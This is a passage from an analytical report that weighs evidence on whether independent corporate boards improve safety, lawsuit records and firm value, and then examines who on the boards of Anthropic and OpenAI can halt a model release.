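American injury rates were falling generally, which may explain some or all of the 9%. In 2000 and 2001, workplaces of noncompliant firms had nearly 4.4 more cases a year per 100 full-time employees than those of compliant firms. As with share-price volatility, the same proportional fall in both groups would therefore look like an effect of the new boards. For example, if better machinery cut every rate by a quarter, the gap would shrink by 1.1 cases, or 11% of an average rate of 10. However, a general decline would not obviously be concentrated at companies with employee-friendly owners, so the link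 with ownership makes Guo and Wang's interpretation more convincing.

Employers also record injuries themselves, and a chief executive whose bonus depends on the injury rate has a reason to want fewer reports. Government inspectors find safety violations, so the fall in violations is a useful check, although inspectors choose some workplaces for their high reported injury rates.

More seriously, *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper presented at an accounting conference in January 2022, reaches the opposite conclusion. It also treats the Sarbanes-Oxley period as a natural experiment. It reports that injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards and that those companies became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. It suggests that outside directors may press for higher short-term profits.

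The two results differ on both the injuries and how boards are supposed to have reduced them, so they can't both describe the same companies. Ownership might explain the conflict if the second sample had more short-term investors, but nobody has shown this. Guo and Wang's result is better supported, with two separate measures of safety and a pattern across companies that their theory predicts. But a single conflicting study of the same reform is enough to make the 9% figure provisional.

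Ordinary injury rates are also a poor guide to catastrophes. Martin (2026), who urges boards to focus on serious incidents, notes that the American rate of preventable deaths at work was 2.9 per 100,000 workers in 2013 and 3 in 2023, despite a decade of safety programmes. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig had a good record on routine injuries before it exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. Malm and Mobbs put BP's legal and clean-up costs at about $54 billion.

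### Lawsuits over products, jobs and pollution

Malm and Mobbs studied a much wider range of harm. They read 33,268 suits filed against large American companies from 1996 to 2011 and sorted them into fourteen categories. Labour suits, mainly over discrimination and other employee rights, were the most common at about 30%. Securities suits, the kind most studies of boards and lawsuits examine, made up only 4%.

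They compared companies that the reforms had forced to change with companies that already complied. The affected group included companies with no independent majority in 2000 and companies whose audit committees were not fully independent in 1998, so the estimates combine the effects of two reforms. The table gives their regression estimates as percentages, each showing the change in the number of suits at affected companies relative to the change at the others.

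| Type of lawsuit | Relative change after the rules |
|---|---|
| All types | −41% |
| Environmental | −71% |
| Product liability | −67% |
| Pensions and benefits | −49% |
| Medical liability | −45% |
| General liability | −44% |
| Labour | −30% |
| Securities | −27% (not statistically significant) |

The total reflects a rise in suits of about 58% at compliant companies and a fall of about 7% at the affected ones, after Malm and Mobbs allowed for size, industry and profitability. The estimate for securities suits could easily be due to chance, which matches the weak evidence on fraud.

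The two-thirds drops in product and environmental suits are too large to accept at face value. Before the rules, the affected companies faced about four times as many product suits and five times as many environmental suits as similar companies that already complied. Most companies face no such suits in a year and a few face dozens, so a handful of heavily sued companies can create such a gap. Once those companies' suits tailed off, the gap would have closed regardless of who sat on the board.

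Malm and Mobbs also ran the comparison controlling for permanent differences between companies. The fall in total suits shrank to about 0.6 a year, against an average of 2.5, and was only marginally statistically significant. The falls in pension and environmental suits were significant, but those in product, medical, general liability and labour suits no longer were. Their data support a modest decline in lawsuits overall but don't establish that independent boards made products safer.

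Lawsuit counts are also an imperfect measure of harm. They include suits that the company won, and a suit over a dangerous product may be filed years after the company decided to sell it.

Some of the decline may have come from adding women to boards. The affected companies raised the share of women on their boards by about 1.3 percentage points more than the others, and Malm and Mobbs suggest that women directors are more cautious about legal risk. Research at Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business on 266 companies from 2002 to 2011 linked boards with more women to safer workplaces. But 1.3 points is about one extra woman for every eight boards, too few to explain much of the estimated decline.

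### What reaches the boardroom

Malm and Mobbs expected outside directors to struggle with problems that begin inside the company, such as bad treatment of staff or poor quality control. To test this, they used characteristics such as company size and the chief executive's time in the job to identify companies likely to have an executive other than the chief executive on the board. They treated these as the companies where inside knowledge matters most.

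Forcing boards to become more independent cut labour lawsuits by about 53% and product lawsuits by about 73% at companies less likely to rely on insiders. At companies likely to rely on insiders, labour lawsuits rose by about 6% and product lawsuits fell by about 15%. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for labour and product lawsuits, but not for pension lawsuits or lawsuits that began outside the company.

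Malm and Mobbs describe this as an increase in labour and product suits at companies where inside knowledge matters. Their figures show only that the benefit found at other companies disappeared at these. The estimates also come from the version of the analysis that does not control for permanent differences between companies, so they have the same weakness as the large headline falls.

Their data do show an increase at companies with the most debt in their industry, where forced board independence was linked to a higher chance of securities and banking suits. At other companies the chance fell. This agrees with Bradley and Chen's finding that lenders to weaker companies charged more after the change.

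Malm and Mobbs use General Motors to illustrate how independent directors can lack inside knowledge. In 2014 the company recalled millions of cars because a faulty ignition switch could cut the engine and disable the airbags. At least 80% of its directors had been independent since 2002. After the scandal broke, directors asked why data about the Chevrolet Cobalt, one of the affected models, had not reached them. Malm and Mobbs argue that more insiders on the board might have helped. But executives who had failed to pass on a warning, or had never received it, might not have done better with a board seat.

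The injury results are compatible with this. Guo and Wang and Malm and Mobbs agree that the rules helped employees on average, and they measured different things, since few of the labour suits concern physical injuries. Directors' access to information may explain much of the remaining difference. Employers have to log injuries, so a director who knows nothing about manufacturing can ask for every factory's rate, compare them and put a target in the chief executive's contract. But only a few engineers may know about a dangerous switch, and a director has to know enough to ask about it.

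Chen and colleagues found the same division in company accounts, where independent directors reduced earnings management only if outsiders could easily learn about the company, and Lie and Yang found it in acquisitions. Economists have developed the idea into a general account of when outside directors add value. For safety, the narrower implication is that independent directors appear to act on problems that somebody has already measured and reported to them.

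After the recall, General Motors added a union representative to its board. Malm and Mobbs note that he was not quite an insider, but he gave the other directors a way to learn about the company's operations without going through its executives.

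## Do independent boards make companies more valuable?

For the average company, adding independent directors seems to make little difference to profits or the share price, though some companies may gain a lot and others lose a lot. Research on injuries, lawsuits and company accounts suggests that outside directors do better when somebody already measures and reports the problem. Duchin and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the value of the whole company.

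### What ordinary comparisons show

Even after decades of comparisons between companies, Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, found no solid evidence that independent directors add value.

Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012), in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, explain why apparent links between board independence and company performance tend to disappear under closer study. Companies often add outsiders after bad results, so a simple comparison can make the new directors look responsible for a recovery that would have happened anyway. Wintoki and colleagues allowed each year's performance to depend on earlier performance, and used each company's history to predict its current board. Across about 6,000 American companies from 1991 to 2003, they found that board structure had no causal effect on current performance.

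Their method accounts for boards that change in response to a company's past. It works less well if directors join because they expect the company to do well, since its past may not reflect those expectations. It also estimates an average effect, which could be zero because independent directors never matter or because they help some companies and hurt others.

### When outsiders should help

Duchin and colleagues set out a small model to separate those two possibilities. Let *C* be the information cost, meaning how hard it is for an outsider to learn what insiders know about the company. *V*ₒᵤₜ(*C*) is the company's value when independent directors control the board, and *V*ᵢₙ(*C*) is its value when insiders do. Both fall as *C* rises, but *V*ₒᵤₜ falls faster, because independent directors depend more on information they have to seek out. The gain from independent control is

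Δ(*C*) = *V*ₒᵤₜ(*C*) − *V*ᵢₙ(*C*)

This gain shrinks as *C* rises and reaches zero at a threshold, *C*\*. Below *C*\*, shareholders do best with independent control, because independent directors are less likely to tolerate waste or self-dealing. Above it, they do best with insider control, because independent directors who can't understand the company make worse decisions.

If every company already had the board that maximized its value, a rule forcing some to change could only reduce value. Duchin and colleagues therefore assume that the chief executive chooses the board and gets a private benefit, *α*, from insider control, such as a quieter life. The chief executive accepts independent control only if Δ(*C*) exceeds *α*.

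To illustrate the effect of a rule, suppose that *V*ₒᵤₜ = 120 − 3*C* and *V*ᵢₙ = 100 − *C*, in millions of dollars, so the two are equal at *C*\* = 10. The chief executive would give up as much as $8 million of company value to keep insider control, and so accepts independent control only when *C* is below 6.

| Information cost | Value under independent control | Value under insider control | Chief executive's choice | Effect of requiring independent control |
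|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 108 | 96 | Independent control | None |
| 8 | 96 | 92 | Insider control | +4 |
| 12 | 84 | 88 | Insider control | −4 |

The rule changes nothing at the first company, helps shareholders at the second and hurts them at the third. A researcher who averaged the results from the second and third companies would find no effect.

In the example, companies with high information costs have fewer outsiders whether boards are chosen to maximize value or to suit selfish chief executives. Only the cut-off differs, at 10 in the first case and 6 in the second, so observing the pattern isn't enough to show which case holds. A forced change can show this, because it raises value only where the chief executive had been blocking a better board.

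### The test

It is hard to observe how little directors know about a company, so Duchin and colleagues measured how hard the company was for stock analysts to understand. Their index combined the number of analysts who forecast the company's earnings, how much those forecasts differed, and how far the average forecast was from the actual figure. They then compared performance in 2000 and 2005.

The core of their equation is

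Δ*V* = *β*Δ*I* + *γ*(Δ*I* × *C*) + other factors

Δ*V* is the change in performance, and Δ*I* is the predicted change in the share of independent directors under the new rules. One more unit of independence therefore changes performance by *β* + *γC*. If *β* is positive and *γ* is negative, outsiders improve performance when information is easy to get and reduce it when information is hard to get.

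Duchin and colleagues found this in their 2010 paper. The table gives the published estimates, which Tung summarises, for a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of independent directors, roughly what the rules added at noncompliant firms.

| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies with the lowest information cost | Quarter with the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of assets | +1.3 points | −1.7 points |
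| Tobin's Q | +8.1% | −15.8% |
| Annual share return | +3.8 points | −2.4 points |

Without the information-cost term, no average effect on any of the three measures was statistically significant.

Directors' financial expertise, academic jobs and executive posts elsewhere made no significant difference to performance, and the main result held after controlling for them. Tung takes this as a sign that outside directors matter more as monitors than as advisers, because expertise should help more with advising than with monitoring.

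Companies seem to have given information cost only a little weight when choosing directors. The share of independent directors was 2.7% lower in the quarter of companies with the highest information cost than in the quarter with the lowest. In the 2007 draft, the gap between companies with low and high information cost shrank from 6.9 points in 1996 to 2.0 points in 2005, as the rules pushed both groups towards similar boards.

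### How far to trust it

The estimates are suspiciously large. Replacing one insider with an outsider on a ten-person board raises the share of independent directors by ten percentage points, and that seems unlikely to reduce a hard-to-understand company's value by almost a sixth.

The effects were even larger in the 2007 draft, where the same rise increased Tobin's Q by 19.3% at companies with low information cost and cut it by 31.3% at those with high information cost. The two versions scale information cost differently, which may explain part of the gap. The draft also estimated that moving from insider to independent control of the board lowered Q by about 73% (1.31 in logarithms) at companies with high information cost. That is hard to believe, because a rule that destroyed nearly three-quarters of many companies' value would have caused an uproar.

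One flaw in the draft could produce such numbers. Its equation includes information cost only in combination with the change in the board. The starting year, 2000, was the peak of the technology boom. If hard-to-understand companies lost value afterwards for reasons unrelated to their directors, the loss would appear in the results as an effect of the change in the board, because the predicted share of outsiders rose at almost every company.

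Atanasov and Black's objection also applies to Duchin and colleagues' main results, which rely on the audit-committee rule. When Atanasov and Black compared only similar companies, the rule had no clear effect on boards.

Analysts' forecasts are also a rough measure of what directors know. Tung points out that directors have far better access to information than analysts do, so a company that analysts struggle to understand may be clear to its own board. Managers can make forecasts more accurate by giving analysts better guidance, so the measure partly reflects how open managers choose to be.

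That openness may change when outsiders join the board. Armstrong and colleagues conclude in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* that companies can adjust their transparency to suit a new board. In contrast, Kim and Lu's evidence suggests that chief executives surround themselves with loyal colleagues and tell the board less.

In the invented example, the change in a company's information cost after the rule matters more than the original cost. If the third company shares more information and its cost falls from 12 to 8, the rule raises its value from 88 to 96. If the second company's chief executive stops sharing information and its cost rises from 8 to 12, the rule lowers its value from 92 to 84.

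The general pattern is more believable than the size of the effects. Chen and colleagues found it in company accounts, and researchers in Thailand found it under a different country's rules. But the American studies all rely on the same reform, and often on the same measures of information cost, so a flaw in either could distort all their results.

### What investors expected

Share prices are a quicker test, because they should move as soon as investors expect a rule to help or hurt. Chhaochharia and Grinstein, in *Corporate Governance and Firm Value* (2007), sorted 1,101 American companies by how many of four requirements they already met: an independent majority on the board and fully independent audit, pay and nominating committees. They matched companies that met at most one with companies of similar size, industry and valuation that met at least three, then compared their share returns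 from November 2001 to October 2002, while Congress and the exchanges were drafting the new rules.

The less compliant companies outperformed their matches by 6% overall, by 18.2% among large companies and by 14.1% among medium-sized ones. Small companies that fell short of the requirements did 12.2% worse than their matches.

This fits Duchin and colleagues' model if small companies are harder to understand, which they often are because fewer analysts follow them. Chhaochharia and Grinstein doubted that the cost of finding and paying new directors could explain a 12.2% loss. They suggested that chief executives of small companies might tell an independent board less, as Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts.

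The less compliant companies did better only where directors held relatively few shares. Where directors owned a lot of the company, extra independence had no measurable effect on the share price, perhaps because investors thought those directors already had a financial reason to supervise management.

Many things besides board rules can affect returns over a twelve-month window. Chhaochharia and Grinstein found no unusual returns in the months before or after the window, which is reassuring. But between 10 October and 1 December 2001, when the accounting scandals worsened, the less compliant companies had lower returns than the companies they were matched with. Some of their later gain could therefore be a recovery from that underperformance rather than a response to the rules, although the results were similar when Chhaochharia and Grinstein matched companies on past performance.

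They also looked at individual days when news about the rules came out. Prices moved significantly on 24 July 2002, when Nasdaq's board approved its proposals, but Congress agreed on Sarbanes-Oxley the same day. The test also can't be used to determine whether the news was good or bad, because nobody knows what investors had already expected.

*Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes* (2015) finds that the companies the director rules affected most did not outperform the market. They took on more debt, and their chief executives held fewer of the company's shares. One interpretation is that companies have several ways to discipline a chief executive. Debt is one, because interest payments leave less money to waste, and a large personal shareholding is another. A company forced to accept more supervision by outsiders may let its chief executive hold fewer shares, which would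 reduce the overall effect of the rules.

### Companies that only changed the labels

Most companies meet a board independence requirement by replacing directors, which changes who sits on the board as well as making it more independent. To separate these effects, Donald Bowen used companies that met the requirement without removing anyone.

Suppose two companies each need one more independent director, and each has a retired finance chief on its board. One retired in 1999 and the other in 2003. Former employees can't count as independent until three years after they leave, so the first company can relabel its finance chief as independent, but the second has to find someone new. Neither finance chief chose a retirement date with the rule in mind, so chance largely determined which company had to find a new director.

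Bowen reports that the companies that relabelled directors significantly outperformed those that replaced them (*Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?*, a 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog). The published study, *Revisiting board independence mandates* (Bowen and Taillard, 2025), puts the difference at 2.7 percentage points of profit relative to assets. This is a large difference, since the average company in Duchin and colleagues' data earned about 12.6% of its assets a year. The two groups had followed similar paths before the rules.

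The companies that replaced directors had higher overheads and lower output per worker. Their boards kept fewer former employees, and the new directors more often joined committees that monitor management. Bowen and Taillard conclude that the replaced directors had contributed useful knowledge of the company. They tested and ruled out two other explanations, that the losses came merely from the disruption of changing directors and that they came from new directors owing their seats to the chief executive.

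Relabelling companies also put a 28.3% larger share of their investment into research and acquisitions than comparable replacing companies did. If a replacing company put in 20%, a similar relabelling company would have put in nearly 26%. Bowen suggests that stricter directors discourage wasteful acquisitions and that less knowledgeable ones struggle to judge research. The first effect would help shareholders and the second would hurt them, but the combined figure doesn't separate the two. Lie and Yang's finding that noncompliant firms cut acquisitions, but not research, suggests that acquisitions account for much of the gap.

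This is probably the best American evidence on average performance, because the companies in both groups had failed the independence test and differed mainly in the kind of former insider they had. One limit is that the companies that replaced directors may have included more family businesses, since a company could not relabel its founder's relatives as independent by waiting.

The result also concerns former employees who now counted as independent, the kind of director that Houston and colleagues linked to an especially high risk of fraud lawsuits. These directors may help a company run efficiently and also make it less likely that anyone questions its accounts. Some of the higher profits at relabelling companies could even come from more flattering accounts, although the gap in output per worker suggests that much of the gain was real.

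Insiders' knowledge may be most useful when the insider doesn't depend entirely on the chief executive. *Are All Inside Directors the Same?* (2011) studies executives who sit on both their own company's board and another company's. Companies with such directors performed better, made better acquisitions and overstated their earnings less often, especially where monitoring was difficult. This may be because good companies produce executives whom other boards want. But share prices also rose when an executive gained an outside seat, so investors seemed to think the seat made the executive a better director.

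### Reforms outside the United States

British companies that added outside directors to meet the Cadbury committee's standard improved their operating performance, both in absolute terms and compared with similar companies. Dahya and McConnell, who studied 1989 to 1996, also found that share prices rose around the announcements of these additions. The code was voluntary, however, so managers who expected performance to improve may have been more willing to add outside directors.

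South Korea's reform is a stronger test because its rules depended on company size. Large companies had to fill half their board seats with outside directors. *The Value of Board Independence in an Emerging Market* (Black and Kim, first version 2006, final version 2012) found that these companies' shares rose sharply relative to those of mid-sized companies when the government announced the reform in 1999. *Some evidence on boards* (Ferri, 2016) lists this study with Duchin and colleagues' as causal evidence that independence raises value. But large companies also had to set up audit committees, so the gain can't be credited to outside directors alone.

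Studies of a much weaker reform in Japan reached conflicting results. A 2014 law required listed companies, about half of which had no outside directors, to have at least one. *Does the mandatory adoption of outside directors improve firm performance?* (Tsukioka, 2018) found that companies that had to add one became more profitable than companies that had already chosen to. Morikawa compared listed companies with unlisted ones and found no significant short-run effect on profits or productivity.

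Tsukioka's comparison could reflect a recovery among companies that had been doing worse for other reasons, while Morikawa's could miss a gain if unlisted companies were improving at the same time. Neither study tests Duchin and colleagues' idea of a board that passes from insiders' control to outsiders', because a lone outsider can't outvote the insiders.

Fauver and colleagues studied board reforms in 41 countries and attributed the rise in company value that followed to rules on independent boards and audit committees. The gain was larger where companies could either comply or explain why not than where they had to comply. Duchin and colleagues' model predicts this, because companies that do better with inside directors can keep them. But the finding is weak support for the model, because most of the estimated gains lost statistical significance when Baker and colleagues re-examined them.

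### Why the answers differ

Differences between countries may explain some of the conflicting results. An independent director can add more value in a country where controlling families move money between companies they own, as critics accused Korea's business groups of doing, than in one where courts and investors already make that difficult. American companies had many independent directors before 2003, and the companies that still had few may have included an unusual number that did well without more.

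A rule that forces hundreds of companies to recruit directors at the same time may lower the quality of the people they find. *The Impact of Governance Reform on Board Functioning* describes evidence that first-time directors filled much of the shortage after Sarbanes-Oxley. If they learned on the job, studies that stop in 2005 would understate the long-run value of independence.

Some independent directors may also have been independent only on paper. Tung reports that Hwang and Kim found that the extra pay chief executives received from socially connected boards predicted lower profits later. A typical increase in that extra pay went with a fall of 0.4 percentage points a year in profit relative to assets. A study that counts such directors as independent will underestimate what a more detached director could do.

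Chhaochharia and Grinstein measured what investors expected in 2002, while Bowen and Taillard measured profits that companies later reported. Both results could be right if investors frightened by Enron overestimated what new directors would achieve.

None of these explanations resolves the disagreement about the average American company. Duchin and colleagues found no significant effect on value, Chhaochharia and Grinstein found a gain, and Bowen and Taillard found a loss. Bowen and Taillard have the most convincing comparison, and it suggests that replacing a knowledgeable insider with an outsider lowers a company's value. It doesn't show that companies would do better with no independent directors.

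### Why a higher value does not mean a safer company

We would learn little about safety even from a precise estimate of how independent boards affect company value, partly because of how researchers calculate Tobin's Q. Duchin and colleagues, like most others, add the market value of a company's shares to the book value of its debts, then divide by the book value of its assets. The book value of debt doesn't fall when lenders become less likely to get their money back, so Tobin's Q doesn't reflect that loss.

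Suppose the company that owed its lenders $80 million, and had to choose between a safe project and a risky one, has assets of $100 million in its accounts. With the safe project, its shares are worth $20 million, so Q is (80 + 20) ÷ 100, or 1.0. With the risky project, its shares are worth $40 million on average, so Q rises to (80 + 40) ÷ 100, or 1.2. But the risky project is worth $10 million less in total, because the lenders lose more than the shareholders gain. A researcher would record a 20% improvement, even though the company had become less valuable and riskier for its lenders.

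Shareholders can also profit at other people's expense in cruder ways. Velikonja's *Independent Directors as a Handy Political Tool* (2013), also on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives price fixing and bribery as examples, since both can raise returns while harming consumers and competitors. Velikonja argues that large investors favour independent directors partly because requiring them displaces tougher regulation that would reduce those returns. If so, a rise in share prices when the exchanges announced their rules could reflect investors' relief that the government had not done more.

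A board that made a company safer could easily look like a failure in these studies, because they measure firm value. Suppose a company can launch a product now or spend six months testing it, at a cost of $30 million in lost profit. Testing would remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm, of which the courts would make the company pay $1 billion. It would therefore save shareholders $10 million on average and everyone else $90 million. Directors who insisted on testing would lower the company's value by $20 million.

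Bowen and Taillard's results may include a real case of this, because adding safety staff or slowing a production line would raise overheads and lower output per worker, just as inefficiency would. Guo and Wang found that noncompliant firms spent more on safety after the rules, and that injuries at their workplaces fell. Nobody has measured how much of the lost profit went to safety spending, and most of it may have been wasted.

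Chhaochharia and Grinstein say their estimates leave out any benefit to employees and creditors. Share prices reflect harm to other people mainly when investors expect the company to pay for it, so they miss much of the harm when victims can't prove who caused it or investors don't know about the danger.

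## What can the boards of AI companies stop today?

A company's board can legally order its executives to hold back any product. AI developers differ in whether executives need approval to release a model and in who can replace directors who refuse it. Of the six leading American developers, only OpenAI has given outsiders an explicit written power to halt a release. Anthropic lets a group of trustees choose most of its directors, but its executives do not appear to need a board vote before a release. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, one or two people hold most of the votes and can replace outside directors who oppose them. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, and its board has only the ordinary powers.

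### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became a listed company on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each and expected to net about $117 billion from that sale and a concurrent private sale, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

The new shareholders got very little say. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed with the SEC on 26 October to register the sale, describes five classes of share.

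| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
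| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

The founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board. Together the founders own about a tenth of the company, judging by the share counts from the filing that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Class F share, which Anthropic can't dilute by issuing more stock, still gives them most of the votes on general matters, so when they agree they can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

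A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four of the seven are enough. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If three founders remain, two of them could still decide shareholder votes.

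After the Class F share disappears, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Ordinary investors would have more votes, but they could replace only about a third of the board each year.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The founders' 50.1% does not apply to most of Anthropic's board seats, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and planned for it to elect more directors over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

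The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Four of the five seats were filled in late October. Neil Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national-security think tank, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve. The fourth trustee, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, joined that month, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

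Three of the trust's four seats belong to Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth is vacant. The other three directors are the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture-capital firm Spark Capital. Holders of preferred stock elected Razavi before the share sale, but the founders' votes now decide that seat too.

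According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, the vacancy began in May 2026, when the technology executive Jay Kreps stepped down. The seat was still empty in late October. While it is empty, the trust has chosen only three of the six sitting directors, which is not a majority. If all six vote, the trust's three need at least one of the Amodeis or Razavi to agree before they can halt a release or dismiss the chief executive.

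An even split could also favour the chief executive. The charter in force in early October let him break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the charter Anthropic adopted at its listing kept this rule, three directors including the chief executive could approve something that the trust's three directors opposed. Filling the seat would end both problems, and only the trustees can nominate someone for it.

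Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic is also a controlled company under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic uses this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Judging by Guo and Masulis's results on dismissals, an independent nominating committee is one of the more valuable protections a company can give up. The committee's independence matters less for directors the trustees select, since, with one exception, the committee doesn't control who gets those seats.

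### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The exception in the nominating committee's powers supports this reading. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, one of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trustees choose someone for that seat, or want to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of the employees.

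One seat can change who controls the board, because the trust has only a four-to-three majority even with no vacancies. If the designated director began to side with the founders on every release, the trustees might try to remove the director, only for the nominating committee to refuse and the employees to back the committee. The founders' side would then have four votes, and the trust's other three directors couldn't stop anything on their own.

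The founders can't do this alone, because they do not vote the employees' Class E shares. But Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on the nominating committee and so has a part in deciding whether to challenge the trustees. Employees are also less detached than trustees. Class E shares have no financial value, but many employees own other shares in Anthropic and would gain from faster growth.

It is a different matter to abolish the trust or take away its right to elect directors. On that, the evidence points to a higher bar:

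- loops found nothing in the September charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Turning its Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes.
- The trust also operates under a separate agreement, which was not public in early October. In its original account, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company described a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.
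- Stokel-Walker, whose article *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) appeared on the day of the listing, reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

The founders' new voting power would make the failsafe easier to use, if the failsafe survived the listing and counts general votes. With a hypothetical threshold of 75%, the founders would start with 50.1%, a majority they lacked before the share sale. They would need another 24.9 points, or about half of the Class A votes, some of which they own themselves.

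Mowshowitz is therefore right that the founders and employees could deprive the trust of the deciding seat in a fight over the board's majority. The evidence doesn't show that they could dissolve the trust on their own. Reuters reported that even if the trust's Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions.

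### What Anthropic's directors can stop

Anthropic's trustees have no direct power over a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the filing, they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Both descriptions can be accurate if the trust acts through the directors it elects, or advises the board and relies on those directors to listen.

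The charter that loops analysed also required Anthropic to notify the trustees before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The notice would give them time to raise an objection with their directors. A transfer covers handing the model to somebody else, but it is not clear that selling access to it through an app would count.

The directors can stop a release by majority vote, but the filing does not clearly require management to bring release decisions to them. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal safety rules, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust.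 Directors could therefore raise the standard for all future models, but each release did not need their approval.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Both are outsiders whom the trust chose, and neither has a background in AI research. The board could legally let this committee hold back a model, but reports on the filing cover only the committee's existence and membership.

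Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against its stated purpose. In the filing, that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law would protect directors who delayed a risky model for that reason, but it would equally protect directors who made an informed decision to release it because Anthropic needed the revenue.

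### The foundation that controls OpenAI

OpenAI's outside directors have stronger formal powers because California and Delaware negotiated for those powers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake. The two states' attorneys general, who supervise charities, agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions.

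The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, contains these main terms:

- The foundation's board alone appoints the directors of the company, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its public mission, to sell itself or most of its assets, or to create other shares that vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' returns.
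- Most of the company's directors must be independent, and its audit, pay and nominating committees must consist entirely of independent directors.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors.

The rule about safety decisions is the clearest difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. If an extra month of testing would cost OpenAI $500 million in sales, its directors would have to ignore that loss, while Anthropic's directors would weigh such a loss against the danger. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, considered this duty the most important concession.

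A determined board could still make a commercial decision and justify it by the mission. Directors might argue, for instance, that a cautious company must release its model now to stay ahead of reckless rivals. The rule prevents them from giving shareholders' profit as the reason, but a court would struggle to tell whether profit was their real motive.

The attorney general can enforce the terms in the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. This gives OpenAI an outside supervisor that Anthropic does not have, although the attorney general mostly just receives notice of major changes and reviews them. The foundation keeps control only while it holds its special Class N shares, and the agreement lets the foundation's board decide whether to give them up.

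The agreement calls the foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but does not use that word for its power to remove them, so another group of shareholders might have a role in removals. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and critics have asked it to confirm that the foundation's powers would survive the sale.

### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation has explicit authority to halt the release of a model, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The foundation and the company also had to sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

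OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of employees, assesses a model's dangers and recommends safeguards under the company's Preparedness Framework. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The board's safety committee can step in after that, and its chair has testified that it has formally delayed two models. A release is halted only if the committee decides to halt it, and it is unclear from the public documents whether a model may go out before the committee has looked at it.

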